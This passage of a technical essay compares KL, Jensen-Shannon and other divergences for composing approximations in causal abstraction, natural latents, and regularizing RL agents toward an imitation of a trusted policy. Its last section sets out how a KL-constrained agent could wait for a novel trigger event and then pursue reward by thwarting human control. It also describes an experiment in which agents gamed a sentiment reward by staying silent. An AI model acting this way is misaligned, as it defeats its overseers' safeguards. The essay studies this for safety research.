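In their example, each air conditioner has settings from 1 to 100, chosen independently and uniformly, and the temperature scale also runs from 1 to 100. The detailed model M has three cases:

- If both air conditioners are at 100, the probability of temperature n is proportional to 1/n².
- If the first is at 100 and the second is not, it is proportional to 1/n³.
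- If the first is at any other setting, it is proportional to 1/100ⁿ, so the temperature is nearly always 1.

M′ deletes the second air conditioner's influence by averaging over its settings, and M″ deletes the first one's influence in the same way. If someone sets both air conditioners to 100, KL(M||M′) is 0.22 nats and KL(M′||M″) is 0.39 nats, but KL(M||M″) is 1.52 nats, more than twice their sum of 0.61.

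The probabilities show where the extra 0.91 comes from. Since log(M/M″) is log(M/M′) plus log(M′/M″),

KL(M||M″) = KL(M||M′) + Σ M(x) log( M′(x)/M″(x) ).

The last sum would be KL(M′||M″) if its weights came from M′, but they come from M.

| Temperature | M | M′ | M″ | log(M′/M″) | Weighted by M′ | Weighted by M |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 61% | 83% | 98.8% | −0.17 | −0.15 | −0.11 |
| 2 | 15% | 10% | 1.1% | 2.27 | 0.24 | 0.35 |
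| 3 | 6.8% | 3.1% | 0.041% | 4.33 | 0.14 | 0.29 |
| 4 or more | 17% | 3.5% | 0.035% | 4.60 | 0.16 | 0.77 |
| Total | | | | | 0.39 | 1.30 |

The second simplification makes temperatures of 4 or more about 100 times rarer. This looks tolerable next to M′, which gives them only 3.5%, but M gives them 17%. The first simplification had already removed most of the cases in which the second one does badly. (The paper prints 0.01% for M″'s chance of a temperature above 1, but its own definitions give 1.2%, against 39% for M.)

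Reversing the KL doesn't make the errors add up. Averaged over the simpler model's predictions, the KL is 0.139 and 0.145 nats for the two steps separately, but 0.44 nats for both together.

Rischel and Weichwald prove that the gap can be arbitrarily large. For any limit on the error of each step, however small, and any total, however large, there are two simplifications that each stay within the limit but whose combined error exceeds the total. Their proof uses distributions with tails like those above, but the effect also appears with only two outcomes. Suppose a detailed model gives a harmful act probability 0.01, a simpler one gives it 0.0001, and the simplest gives it 10⁻⁵⁰. The KL divergence is 0.036 nats for the first step and 0.010 for the second, but 1.1 between the detailed model and the simplest. The same failure affects both proofs about latent variables and agents held close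 to an imitation of a trusted policy.

KL isn't additive for mild errors either. When distributions are close, it behaves like a squared distance, so ten equal steps in the same direction produce about 100 times the divergence of one step.

KL does add up when we average it over all settings of the air conditioners. The two steps then contribute about 0.00002 and 0.0044 nats, and the total is exactly their sum. This follows from the chain rule, because each simplification replaced a mechanism with its average over the same settings. But both air conditioners are at 100 in only one of the 10,000 settings, so KL can be a sound measure of average error here and still not reveal a large error under an unusual intervention like that one.

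### How the Jensen-Shannon distance repairs it

Rischel and Weichwald instead use the Jensen-Shannon distance and take the worst case over interventions. In the example, the two steps have errors of 0.20 and 0.22, and the total error is 0.37, which is less than their sum of 0.42. Calculating the other measures for the same intervention shows which of them also keep the total error within the sum of the step errors.

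| Measure | M to M′ | M′ to M″ | Sum | M to M″ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| KL, detailed model first | 0.22 | 0.39 | 0.61 | 1.52 |
| KL, simpler model first | 0.14 | 0.15 | 0.28 | 0.44 |
| Jensen-Shannon divergence | 0.040 | 0.046 | 0.087 | 0.139 |
| Jensen-Shannon distance | 0.20 | 0.22 | 0.42 | 0.37 |
| Total variation | 0.22 | 0.16 | 0.38 | 0.38 |
| Rényi, order infinity | 3.8 | 4.6 | 8.4 | 8.4 |
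| Wasserstein, in degrees | 1.8 | 0.4 | 2.2 | 2.2 |

The proof needs two main properties, the triangle inequality and the fact that processing two distributions in the same way never moves them further apart. To compare M with M″, translate the predictions of both M and M′ into M″'s variables. By the triangle inequality, the distance from M to M″ is at most the distance from M to M′ plus the distance from M′ to M″, all measured in those variables. The distance from M′ to M″ is the error of the second step. The distance from M to M′ is at most the error of the first step, because translating both predictions in the same way can't increase it. KL has the processing property but doesn't satisfy the triangle inequality.

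The proof doesn't need symmetry, and Rischel and Weichwald accept that an asymmetric measure may be reasonable. Rényi divergence of order infinity is asymmetric and has both properties the proof needs. They also allow a weaker triangle inequality that holds only after each term is raised to some power. The Jensen-Shannon divergence qualifies because its square root obeys the ordinary inequality. In the example, this limits the total divergence to 0.42², or about 0.18, and the actual value is 0.139.

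The Jensen-Shannon divergence between model and reality is also the best possible average score, in bits, in a game that an experimenter could run. The player knows the intervention and sees one set of readings, which come from the real system or the model with equal chance. The player then states a probability that the readings are real and receives a logarithmic score. If experiments have measured this divergence for M, the error of the step from M to M′ limits how much worse M′ can be, without any new experiments.

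This repair has two drawbacks. The Jensen-Shannon distance never exceeds 0.83, so after five steps of 0.2 each, the bound is 1 and rules nothing out. The distance is also barely affected by rare outcomes. M makes temperatures of 4 or more about 480 times as likely as M″ does, yet the distance would hardly change if M″ ruled them out. Someone worried about rare disasters might prefer the Rényi divergence, which adds up along a chain and still reflects the largest ratio between the two models' probabilities.

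### Should the error depend on what the outcomes mean?

Of the measures in the table, only Wasserstein distance takes account of how far apart two temperatures are. In *Approximate Causal Abstraction*, Beckers, Eberhardt and Halpern (2019) let the modeller choose a metric on outcomes. The error is the average distance between the predicted and actual outcomes, under the intervention that makes this average largest. They call the choice "application-dependent", since one researcher may ignore errors about height while another cares about height and ignores gender.

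Rischel and Weichwald note that this amounts to using a Wasserstein distance, and they raise two objections. First, a metric on the simple model's variables presupposes the abstraction being judged, because the modeller has to decide how much each variable matters just after inventing it. Second, a modeller who knows enough about the intended use to choose a metric could judge the simple model by the actions it recommends, without comparing it to a reference model.

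The first objection is strong when someone is searching for useful variables and doesn't yet know what they will mean, but weaker when the variables are familiar and the stakes are known, as when one outcome is a patient's death. The second objection assumes a single known task, but people often know which errors would be serious without knowing every decision a model will inform. A measure that avoids a metric still isn't neutral, because treating all errors alike is also a judgement about what matters. In the air-conditioner example, the choice of measure changes which simplification looks worse. KL puts most of the error in the second step, while Wasserstein distance puts more than 80% in the first step, which lowers the average predicted temperature by 1.8 degrees.

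A metric also makes composition harder. Suppose a detailed model predicts a temperature and a simple one predicts only whether an alarm goes off at 30 degrees. Readings of 29.9 and 30.1 are close in the detailed model, but only one sets off the alarm, so they are far apart in the simple model if a false alarm has serious consequences. Wasserstein errors add up only if translation into the simple model never stretches distances, as Rischel and Weichwald state. Beckers and colleagues likewise found that approximating the detailed model with error α and then abstracting it exactly can give a final error of kα, where k is the most that the translation stretches any error.

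### What later methods chose

Zennaro, Turrini and Damoulas (2022), the first researchers to try to learn abstractions automatically, chose the Jensen-Shannon distance for its compositionality in *Towards Computing an Optimal Abstraction for Structural Causal Models*. In *Jointly Learning Consistent Causal Abstractions Over Multiple Interventional Distributions*, Zennaro, Drávucz and colleagues (2023) then trained a system to minimize the worst-case distance over interventions. They applied it to small datasets on electric-vehicle battery manufacturing from laboratories in France and the UK, which had recorded the process in different ways.

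Their research also exposed a problem that no choice of divergence can solve. A simple model with one variable that has only one possible value always predicts correctly, so its error is zero. Zennaro, Turrini and Damoulas therefore added a penalty for lost information. In their lung cancer example, dropping a variable for environmental stress caused no abstraction error but an information loss of 0.44.

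Other methods use optimal transport, the problem that defines Wasserstein distance. Felekis, Damoulas and Giampouras (2025), in *Distributionally Robust Causal Abstractions*, cite one from 2024. Their own method uses Wasserstein distance differently, to describe how far the background noise in a system might drift from the noise in the data, and then looks for the abstraction with the smallest worst-case error within that range. Their general definition of the error leaves the choice of discrepancy open.

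Researchers have since returned to KL, mostly because it is convenient. *Validating Causal Abstraction Metrics on Simulated Complex Systems* (Méloux, Pimentel and colleagues, 2026) describes two earlier methods that average KL over interventions, which lets researchers estimate the error from samples. *Causal Abstraction Learning based on the Semantic Embedding Principle* (2025) uses KL for Gaussian models and notes that any distance would be zero at the correct answer. That is a good defence of KL if an exact abstraction exists and the method finds it, because a chain of abstractions that each have zero error also has zero error overall under any of these measures.

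KL divergence is less helpful when abstractions are approximate. *Learning Consistent Causal Abstraction Networks* (2026) links many models in a network and minimizes the sum of the KLs over the links, for Gaussians with mean zero. But small KLs between neighbors can hide a larger one between distant models. For three such Gaussians with variances 4, 2 and 1, the KL from each to the next is 0.15 nats, but the KL from the first to the last is 0.81. A small sum is therefore weaker evidence about models several links apart than it appears to be.

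Méloux and colleagues prove that average errors do add up under total variation, provided that the interventions tested at each level match. For KL they give a correction. For three distributions P, Q and R, KL(P||R) exceeds the sum of the two steps by at most

2 × TV(P, Q) × the largest absolute value of log(Q/R).

In the air-conditioner example, this allows an excess of 2.0 nats, and the actual excess is 0.91. They conclude that good intermediate abstractions still give a good final one if the log-ratio is bounded. But the allowed excess shrinks only with the square root of the first step's KL. With ratios of up to 100, guaranteeing an excess below 0.01 nats this way requires a first-step KL of at most about 0.000002 nats. For Gaussians with different variances, the log-ratio is unbounded and the correction gives no guarantee.

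### Simplified circuits

Interpretability researchers often try to explain a neural network's behaviour with a circuit, a small part of the network that they believe produces it. A circuit is a simplified causal model, and a natural way to score it is the KL divergence between the full network's output and its own. *CAuSE* (2025), a method for explaining classifiers in words, also compares a network with a simpler model. It sets one of the network's neurons to the value it had on one input while the network processes another, makes the matching change in the simpler model, and uses KL to train that model to match the altered network's output probabilities.

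Whether such scores run into the air-conditioner problem depends on what each version is compared with. If a researcher prunes a network to a circuit, replaces the circuit with a smaller one and then describes the smaller circuit in words, small KLs at each stage do not guarantee that the description is faithful to the original network. This is easier to fix than in most sciences because the original network is still available. Researchers can compare every version with it directly, which removes the need for a triangle inequality. The stage-by-stage comparisons matter again when direct comparison requires too many resources, or when the final description is too informal to produce probabilities.

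Even a direct comparison can miss errors if the researcher tests the wrong interventions. Méloux and colleagues tried more than thirty metrics on ten simulated systems with known explanations. In one test, an output normally copied a middle variable, but a backup path could also switch it on. The backup path worked only when someone disturbed two variables that the explanation had left out as irrelevant. On metrics computed without disturbing those variables, the false explanation got as good a score as the true one. A different divergence would not have helped, because without that disturbance the two systems behaved identically.

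## Natural latents: a proof that failed under KL and succeeded under Jensen-Shannon

KL's lack of a triangle inequality also made a proof about concepts fail. In *Natural Latents*, Wentworth and Lorell (2025) ask what would guarantee that one agent's internal concepts can be translated into another's. For example, a person and an AI might make identical predictions about the weather but explain it in quite different terms, so it isn't obvious that the AI's concepts can be expressed using the person's.

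The setup has two agents, Alice and Bob, who agree on the joint distribution of two observables, X₁ and X₂. Each explains the observables with a latent variable, meaning one that nobody observes directly. Bob may use any latent that accounts for the correlation between X₁ and X₂. Alice wants to be sure her latent is a function of his, whichever he picks.

### Mediation and redundancy

Suppose X₁ is the reading from a weather station in a valley and X₂ is the reading from one on a hilltop. Each reads "cold" or "warm". Half of all days are cold, and each station independently gets 1% of days wrong. Let the latent Λ be whether the day is actually cold.

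A latent mediates between the observables if they are independent once you know it. Here Λ mediates exactly, because the stations make their mistakes independently. A latent is redundant if either observable alone gives you as much information about it as both together. Here Λ is only approximately redundant, because a second reading sometimes exposes a mistake in the first. Wentworth and Lorell call a latent with both properties a natural latent. One of their examples is the temperature of a gas. You can measure it from any sizeable chunk, and distant chunks are nearly independent once you know it.

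To measure how badly a condition fails, they build a version of the true distribution P in which it holds exactly, then take the KL from P to that version:

mediation error = KL( P(X₁, X₂, Λ) || P(Λ) P(X₁|Λ) P(X₂|Λ) ),

redundancy error = KL( P(X₁, X₂, Λ) || P(X₁, X₂) P(Λ|X₁) ).

The second redundancy error has the same formula, except that it ends in P(Λ|X₂). In the weather example, the mediation error is 0 and both redundancy errors are 0.041 nats. A constant latent would have no redundancy error, but its mediation error would be 0.60 nats because it explains none of the correlation.

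These errors define a "stochastic" natural latent. A "deterministic" one must meet a stricter redundancy condition, under which either reading alone determines its value. The error is the entropy left in Λ after one reading, which is 0.056 nats here. If Λ also included an unrelated coin flip, the stochastic errors would stay the same, but the deterministic ones would rise by ln 2, or 0.69 nats.

### What KL proves

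Each condition corresponds to a Bayes net, a diagram showing which variables depend directly on which. KL suits these diagrams because the chain rule splits it into one term per variable. Each term is the information that earlier variables give about that variable beyond what the diagram allows. The mediation error, for instance, reduces to I(X₁;X₂|Λ), the information the two readings still share once Λ is known. All the terms are averages over P, so a proof can take pieces from several diagrams and add their errors.

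The main theorem in *Natural Latents* works this way. Let A be Alice's latent and B be Bob's. If B has mediation error ε_med, and either observable alone determines A to within an entropy of ε_red, then

H(A|B) ≤ ε_med + 2ε_red,

where H(A|B) is the entropy left in A once B is known. *Stability of Natural Latents in Information Theoretic Terms* restates the theorem using mutual information, and in that language the argument is short:

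H(A|B) = I(A;X₁|B) + H(A|B,X₁) ≤ I(X₁;X₂|B) + H(A|X₂) + H(A|X₁).

Wentworth and Lorell give an example with a coin of unknown bias, where every bias is equally likely beforehand. Carol flips it 1,000 times, notes which side came up more often, and then flips it another 1,000 times. The bias mediates exactly between the two batches. The second batch leaves 0.058 bits of uncertainty about which side came up more often in the first, so the theorem guarantees that the bias determines that side to within about 0.12 bits.

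They also prove that only natural latents have this guarantee. Bob can use X₁ itself as his latent, because X₁ and X₂ are independent given X₁. If the guarantee holds, Alice's latent must then be a function of X₁. Bob could also use X₂, so her latent must be a function of X₂ as well, which is the redundancy condition.

The theorem assumes that Alice and Bob make exactly the same predictions about the observables. *Natural Latents Are Not Robust To Tiny Mixtures* shows that if their predictions differ by even a small KL divergence, their natural latents can be very different.

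### The resampling claim

In August 2025, Wentworth and Lorell published a different result in *Resampling Conserves Redundancy (Approximately)*. If a latent is redundant, you should be able to throw it away and get an equally good one by looking at a single observable. So draw a new latent Λ′ from P(Λ|X₁), using only the valley reading. The hilltop reading then gives no information about Λ′ beyond what the valley reading gives, so one redundancy condition holds exactly. They claimed that the other nearly holds too. If both of the original redundancy errors were at most ε, the remaining error would be at most 9ε. (The post resamples from X₂, but the two observables are interchangeable.)

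The proof had three steps:

1. Hide the latent most of the time, showing its real value only with some small probability. This shrinks every error by the same factor, so it is enough to prove the theorem for tiny errors.
2. When errors are tiny, replace KL with twice the squared Euclidean distance between the square roots of the probabilities.
3. Euclidean distance obeys the triangle inequality. Three hops of length √ε (up to a constant) get from one end to the other, so the total distance is at most 3√ε, and squaring it gives 9ε.

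The mistake is that step 1 does not justify the approximation in step 2. The approximation needs the ratio of the two probabilities to be close to 1, as Sason and Verdú's theorem also requires, but step 1 makes the probabilities small without changing their ratio. If P gives an event probability 0.01 and Q gives it 0.0001, hiding the latent 99.9% of the time turns these into 0.00001 and 0.0000001, which still differ by a factor of 100.

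### The counterexample

Jeremy Gillen and Alfred Harwood found the flaw that October while working through the proof, hoping to tighten its bound. In their example, the new error was more than 10 times the larger of the two old errors. Wentworth and Lorell had already found similar cases in their own numerical searches and attributed them to rounding error. Gillen and Harwood also suspected rounding error until exact arithmetic confirmed the result.

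A simplified version of their example uses the two weather stations again, with snow as the latent. On half of all days, both stations read cold, and it snows on half of those days. On nearly all other days, both read warm and it never snows. With a small probability u, the valley reads cold and the hilltop reads warm, and again it never snows.

Before resampling, snow is almost perfectly redundant. The redundancy error is exactly zero for the hilltop reading and about 0.69u for the valley reading, because on a split day the valley reading implies a 50% chance of snow when there is none.

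If we now resample snow from the valley reading alone, it snows on half of the split days, though it never snowed on those days under P. Someone who sees only that the hilltop is warm gives snow a probability of about u, while someone who also sees the valley reading gives it ½. When u is one in a million, the second probability is about 500,000 times the first.

| Probability u of a split day | KL error before | KL error after | Growth under KL | Growth under Jensen-Shannon |
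|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10⁻³ | 6.9 × 10⁻⁴ | 3.3 × 10⁻³ | 4.7 times | 1.8 times |
| 10⁻⁶ | 6.9 × 10⁻⁷ | 6.7 × 10⁻⁶ | 9.7 times | 1.8 times |
| 10⁻¹² | 6.9 × 10⁻¹³ | 1.4 × 10⁻¹¹ | 20 times | 1.8 times |

The growth under KL has no limit, so no constant could replace the 9. (The theorem assumed that every combination of values has some probability, but giving the missing ones a minute probability barely changes these figures.)

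With Lorell's help, Gillen and Harwood strengthened their own example to show the same thing. In the stronger version, it occasionally snows on a split day, but a split day is r times as likely to be dry as snowy. As the rare events become rarer, the new error approaches 5(r + 1)/11 times the sum of the old ones, which is 455 times at r = 1,000. When they also include the mediation error in another example, the new error is still 9.8 times the largest of the original three.

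### Where the average is taken

Three distributions help to show what went wrong:

- Q = P(X₁, X₂) P(Λ|X₁), with the latent resampled from the valley reading.
- S = P(X₁, X₂) P(Λ|X₂), with the latent resampled from the hilltop reading.
- R = P(X₁, X₂) Q(Λ|X₂), with the latent resampled from the valley and then from the hilltop.

The original errors are KL(P||Q) and KL(P||S), both averages over P. The new error is KL(Q||R), an average over Q. A small KL(P||Q) places little restriction on Q where P has almost no probability, such as on snow on split days. The new error weights those days by their probability under Q, so they count toward it.

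A few days after the refutation, in the comments on their post, Wentworth and Lorell proved a result that isolates the problem:

KL(P||R) ≤ KL(P||Q) + KL(P||S).

Resampling twice is therefore harmless if the error is still weighted by P. With u at one in a million, KL(P||R) is 5.0 × 10⁻⁷ nats, below the sum of 6.9 × 10⁻⁷, while KL(Q||R), which is weighted by Q, is 6.7 × 10⁻⁶. The same change of weights made small errors add up to a large one in the air-conditioner example.

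The claim still fails if we reverse every KL divergence. Suppose instead that on split days the valley is warm and the hilltop is cold, that it snows on half of those days, and that it also snows with probability u when both stations read warm. The reversed error then grows by a factor of about 6.6 when u is one in a million and 14 when u is one in a trillion.

### The proof with Jensen-Shannon

At the end of October, Lorell published a proof that resampling works if Jensen-Shannon divergence replaces KL throughout. Let d be the Jensen-Shannon distance, the square root of the divergence. The original errors are ε₁ = d(P, Q)² and ε₂ = d(P, S)², and the new error is d(Q, R)².

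For a given hilltop reading, S averages the latent's distribution P(Λ|X₁, X₂) over the possible valley readings, and R averages P(Λ|X₁) with the same weights. Averaging two sets of distributions in the same way can't move them further apart, so d(S, R) ≤ √ε₁. The step from S to R also works under KL.

**From Q to S.** The triangle inequality, which KL lacks, gives

d(Q, S) ≤ d(Q, P) + d(P, S) = √ε₁ + √ε₂.

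**From Q to R.** A second use of the triangle inequality gives

d(Q, R) ≤ d(Q, S) + d(S, R) ≤ 2√ε₁ + √ε₂.

Squaring this gives a new redundancy error of at most (2√ε₁ + √ε₂)². If both original errors are 0.01, the bound is (0.2 + 0.1)² = 0.09. This is 9 times the original error, the same factor as in the failed theorem, because this proof also makes three hops. In the snow example ε₂ is zero, so the bound allows the error to grow by a factor of 4, and it actually grows by a factor of 1.8.

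Lorell proves a similar bound for mediation, which the August post did not cover. If the original mediation error is ε_med, the new one is at most (2√ε₁ + √ε_med)². The proof uses the triangle inequality to combine the distances from Q to P, from P to the version of P in which mediation holds exactly, and from that version to the corresponding version of Q.

As with causal models, total variation would also work and would give a simpler bound of 2ε₁ + ε₂, which is 0.03 when both errors are 0.01.

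### What Jensen-Shannon gives up

In the snow example, the KL from Q to P is infinite because resampling gives Q some probability of snow on days when P gives it none. These new snowy days add little to the Jensen-Shannon divergence, which is about 2 × 10⁻⁷ when u is one in a million. The rare temperatures in the air-conditioner example also added little to it.

The bound also stops being informative while the two original errors are still quite small. Once each is about 0.077, the bound reaches 0.69, the maximum possible Jensen-Shannon divergence.

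The proofs in *Natural Latents* use the chain rule to add errors variable by variable. Jensen-Shannon doesn't obey the chain rule, so switching to it would also mean finding a new argument for each proof, possibly with a worse constant. Lorell remarks that KL is a fundamental quantity with a clear meaning, whereas Jensen-Shannon looks somewhat ad hoc. Here P is the true distribution before resampling and Q is the true distribution afterwards, so the view that KL is meant to be asymmetric doesn't settle the choice between the two divergences.

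### What depended on the failed proof

The main result lost was *(∃ Stochastic Natural Latent) Implies (∃ Deterministic Natural Latent)*, which Wentworth and Lorell posted the day after the resampling claim. It stated that whenever a stochastic natural latent exists, a deterministic one exists with errors not much larger. The proof resampled the latent to make one redundancy condition exact, improved the result until no error could fall without another rising, and then merged values of the latent that gave identical predictions. Without the resampling claim, the first step fails, and they couldn't repair it. They had expected the theorem to be foundational for nearly all their later work on natural latents. While checking the counterexample, they estimated a more than 80% chance that the flaw was fatal to a large part of their theory.

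*Natural Latents* came out in September 2025, between the claim and its refutation, but its theorems don't use resampling. They deal with deterministic latents from the start, and every average in the proofs is over P. The post introducing the paper explains that an earlier version had used stochastic latents, which gave weaker guarantees and needed an awkward caveat throughout. The refutation removed the assurance that little was lost by switching to deterministic latents. For a while, it was possible that some systems had good stochastic natural latents but no good deterministic ones, and the September theorems would have been of little use for those systems.

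Gillen and Harwood kept looking for such a system, still using KL. In the worst case they found, the deterministic errors summed to about 1.82 times the stochastic ones (*Small Steps Towards Proving Stochastic → Deterministic Natural Latent*, 2026). They concluded that the theorem was probably true, but they couldn't prove it.

Lorell proved it in August 2026, after spending about a month getting language models to write the proof in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. *Redux Stochastic Natural Latent Implies Deterministic* measures all the errors with KL. It shows that for any two observables with finitely many values, some deterministic latent has a total error at most 1,771 times that of any stochastic latent. Readers soon lowered the constant to 698 and then to 96, again with proofs in Lean. One of them also showed that the constant can't be lower than about 1.95,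 and extended the result to any number of observables, with a bound that depends on how many there are.

The size of the constant matters in practice. If the stochastic errors sum to 0.01 nats, a factor of 2 would guarantee a deterministic latent with errors of at most 0.02, which is useful. A factor of 96 guarantees errors of at most 0.96, which is worse than the 0.60 that the constant latent gets in the first weather example.

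The theorem also depends on adding the errors together. A commenter posted an example, worked out by Claude Opus 5, in which the deterministic latent must have no more mediation error than the stochastic one. The observables are two correlated bits. The stochastic latent reveals X₁ with probability λ and otherwise reveals nothing, and a deterministic latent can't randomize in this way. Any deterministic latent that mediates at least as well has at least 1/λ times the redundancy error, a factor that grows without limit as λ approaches 0.

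Wentworth and Lorell's conclusion was therefore true under KL, even though a step they used to reach it was false. It is less clear whether they should keep KL. Lorell wrote in October 2025 that they weren't sure whether to switch everything to Jensen-Shannon, and that finding the right measure was one of their next steps. They had also considered scoring a latent only by its predictions about the observables, but that can't test redundancy, because Q and S have the same distribution over X₁ and X₂ as P, however bad the latent is. The 2026 theorem weakens the case for abandoning KL, but anyone who wants to resample a latent and keep a guarantee on its errors still needs a different measure.

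## Regularizing to an imitation of a trusted policy: theorems and an experiment

The resampling proof failed because an error can be small under one distribution's weights and large under another's. RLHF runs the same risk because its reference policy only approximates the behavior of people a designer might trust to avoid certain outcomes. Nobody knows the probability those people would give to every possible response, so developers train a model to imitate people and penalize the agent for moving away from that model. Cohen, Bengio and colleagues (2024), in *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do*, ask how much protection this gives when the imitation is good but imperfect.

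### Two small KLs and an infinite one

The designer wants KL(agent||trusted) to be small, so that the agent rarely does things the trusted people would almost never do. The RLHF penalty instead keeps KL(agent||imitator) small, where the imitator is a policy trained by maximum likelihood on what the trusted people did. That training makes KL(trusted||imitator) small, but demonstrations can't be used to do the same for KL(imitator||trusted). As *Learning safe, constrained policies via imitation learning* (2025) points out, a KL averaged over the imitator's own actions requires the trusted policy's probabilities for those actions, and the imitator only has examples of what the trusted people did.

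Cohen and colleagues prove with two outcomes that this doesn't follow. Suppose the trusted people never commit some harmful act, the imitator commits it with probability 0.005, and the agent copies the imitator exactly. Then

KL(trusted||imitator) = ln(1/0.995) ≈ 0.005 nats,

KL(agent||imitator) = 0,

KL(agent||trusted) = ∞.

The first KL can be as small as you like, as long as the imitator gives the act some probability. The agent can also do worse than copy the imitator, since a budget of 2.3 nats lets it raise the probability of the act from 0.5% to 56%.

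The paper calls this result "No triangle inequality", but KL's asymmetry is enough to cause the problem in this example. Because the agent and the imitator are identical, a symmetric measure that put the imitator close to the trusted people would put the agent equally close. Total variation and Jensen-Shannon distance also satisfy the triangle inequality, so two small distances guarantee a small total, but that is weak protection against disasters. With a total variation of 0.005, the agent could still commit the act one time in 200.

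### How a careful imitator leaves an opening

Theorem 1 shows that even an ideal imitator leaves this kind of opening in new situations. The theorem's Bayesian imitator considers every computer program that could be generating the demonstrator's actions, gives each a prior weight of 2^(−length in bits), and updates the weights according to how well each program predicts them. This is Solomonoff induction, an idealized form of prediction that Ray Solomonoff developed in the 1960s.

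The argument goes as follows:

1. Choose an event E that has never happened and is easy to describe, such as the agent being about to send its first email to the White House.
2. Take any program the imitator is considering, and write a variant that behaves identically until E happens and then pursues the agent's reward almost optimally.
3. The variant is longer by at most Δ bits, which cover a description of E, a description of the reward, a number used in searching for a good policy, and a small constant. Its prior weight is therefore at least 2^(−Δ) times the original's.
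4. Until E happens, the program and its variant make identical predictions, so no amount of data changes the ratio of their weights.
5. When E does happen, the variants together hold at least 2^(−Δ) of the total weight. The imitator therefore gives every sequence of actions at least 2^(−Δ) times the probability that the reward-seeking policy gives it.

The KL of the reward-seeking policy from the imitator is then at most Δ bits, or 0.69Δ nats, over the rest of the agent's life. (The paper divides by log 2 instead of multiplying, which gives a looser bound that still holds.) An agent that maximizes reward within that KL limit must get at least as much reward as this policy, so its reward will be close to the maximum.

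If Δ is 20 bits, for example, the imitator assigns a probability of about one in a million to the demonstrator suddenly becoming a reward maximizer. An agent allowed a KL divergence of 14 nats from the imitator can make this behaviour certain, and 2.3 nats is enough for a 20% chance, as in the earlier comparison with quantilizers. The trusted people's good behaviour doesn't prevent this, because the imitator has never seen them act after E. The argument doesn't depend on heavy-tailed errors either, since the reward lies between 0 and 1.

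The agent can also wait for a suitable event before it deviates from the imitator. By the chain rule, copying the imitator adds nothing to the KL divergence, so the agent still has its whole KL budget when the first such event occurs.

Step 5 limits the probability ratio for every sequence, so the Rényi divergence is also at most Δ bits at every order. A quantilizer that caps this ratio at 2^Δ could follow the same policy, but capping it at 10 would still keep such behaviour rare.

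Without an optimizer, the opening matters much less, because a one-in-a-million behaviour stays rare when you sample from the imitator. In *Imitation Learning is Probably Existentially Safe* (2025), Cohen and Hutter reject six arguments that advanced imitators of humans would threaten humanity with extinction. The danger in Theorem 1 comes from adding reinforcement learning, which gives the agent a reason to look for such behaviour.

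### Why more data barely helps

Simple unprecedented events become harder to find only slowly as training data grows. Cohen and colleagues suggest comparing the simplest new thing that happened to you in the last month with the simplest new thing that happened in your second month of life. They prove that the complexity of the simplest unprecedented event still to come eventually grows more slowly than any computable function that tends to infinity.

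The proof uses the step count as the event. After a billion steps, the agent has not yet reached step 2³¹, and describing that step takes only a few bits because only the exponent is needed. After a trillion steps, describing the next power of two takes less than one bit more. The proposition doesn't limit how long the agent must wait for the simplest event, and some such events might come after its lifetime ends. But the next power of two is never more steps away than the agent has already taken.

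The number used in step 3 is harder to assess. It is the target reward multiplied by the probability of the entire history so far. Specifying this tiny number to within 1% could take roughly 40 bits after a billion steps and 50 after a trillion, unless the history has a pattern that shortens the description. So the KL divergence may grow slowly, with the logarithm of the amount of data. Even a Δ of 100 bits is only 69 nats. An agent that departs from its reference by 0.02 nats per token, as in the earlier style example, reaches that total in about 3,500 tokens.

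The theorem assumes that near-maximal reward is bad. Cohen and colleagues are considering an agent that could secure maximal reward permanently only by thwarting human control and setting its own reward. The theorem also describes an imitator that no computer can run. Cohen and colleagues cite Ilya Sutskever's argument that neural networks generalize well because they approximate a preference for short programs, but they don't assume the theory applies to real networks, so they ran an experiment.

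### A teacher that learned to say nothing

In the experiment, the agent played a teacher talking with a student. Mixtral-8x7B, an open language model, played the student and also served as the agent's reference policy. A sentiment classifier scored each student reply from 0 (negative) to 1 (positive), and the agent received that score as its reward. Each conversation lasted 256 tokens.

Cohen and colleagues first tried the usual penalty, with a fixed weight on each token's KL. Either the agent found a strategy whose reward far outweighed the penalty, or the penalty was so strong that the agent learned nothing. They switched to a network that mixes its own next-token distribution with Mixtral's to stay within a KL budget for the whole conversation. They trained three agents with a budget of 20 nats and four with 10, and discarded one of the 10-nat agents because it got much less reward than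 the others.

The agents learned to stay silent. An empty teacher turn tends to produce an empty student reply, which the classifier scores as neutral, for a reward of 0.5. Empty turns are short, so many of these rewards fit into one conversation. The 20-nat agents used much of their KL budget on the first few turns, after which Mixtral assigned a higher probability to more silence, so each further empty turn added little divergence. They also used some of the budget to switch from double to single spacing, which made room for still more replies. The 10-nat budget was too small to guarantee silence, but agents with that budget used nearly all of it to make silence more likely, with moderate success.

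GPT-3.5-turbo then compared pairs of transcripts. It usually preferred the teacher with less optimization:

| Pair of teachers | Which usually won | Judged better | Judged more complex or unpredictable |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mixtral and the 20-nat agents | Mixtral | 88.7% ± 3.6 | 96.0% ± 2.2 |
| Mixtral and the 10-nat agents | Mixtral | 84.7% ± 4.1 | 71.0% ± 5.1 |
| The 10-nat and 20-nat agents | 10-nat | 82.3% ± 4.3 | 85.7% ± 4.0 |

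The ranges are 95% confidence intervals.

Cohen and colleagues also retrained the agents on 512-token conversations with the same total KL budgets. Although this halved the KL allowed per token, the 10-nat agents were silent about as often as before, and the 20-nat agents were silent more often. Once an agent has used some of its KL budget to establish a pattern, a longer conversation gives it more time to benefit. Cohen and colleagues conclude that developers should think about the total KL instead of the KL per token.

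They suspect that the agents had moved further from real human behaviour than from Mixtral. If one conversation in 22,000 had a teacher who kept silent like this, a policy that always did so would be 10 nats from the data, since e¹⁰ is about 22,000. They doubt that such conversations are even that common. Their suspicion is an informal guess, because nobody can calculate the agents' KL divergence from the process that produced Mixtral's training data.

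The experiment supports the idea that an agent can steer an imitator into simple, unusual behaviour with only a small KL penalty, but it leaves several parts of the theory untested. In the theorem, the bad behaviour is easy to describe because it maximizes a simply described reward, whereas the silence in the experiment is simple for reasons unrelated to the classifier. Mixtral isn't an explicit Bayesian imitator, and no agent waited for an unprecedented event before changing its behaviour. The damage was also mild. Cohen and colleagues thought the systems of 2024 were too weak to show the full failure, but that judgement doesn't apply to the much stronger agents of 2026. They also didn't train an agent with any other divergence, so the case against the alternatives rests on theory.

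### Total variation with a perfect reference

In Theorem 2, the reference is the trusted policy itself, with no imitation error, and the limit is on total variation instead of KL. The best policy within that limit raises the probability of an action only if the action is optimal for the reward.

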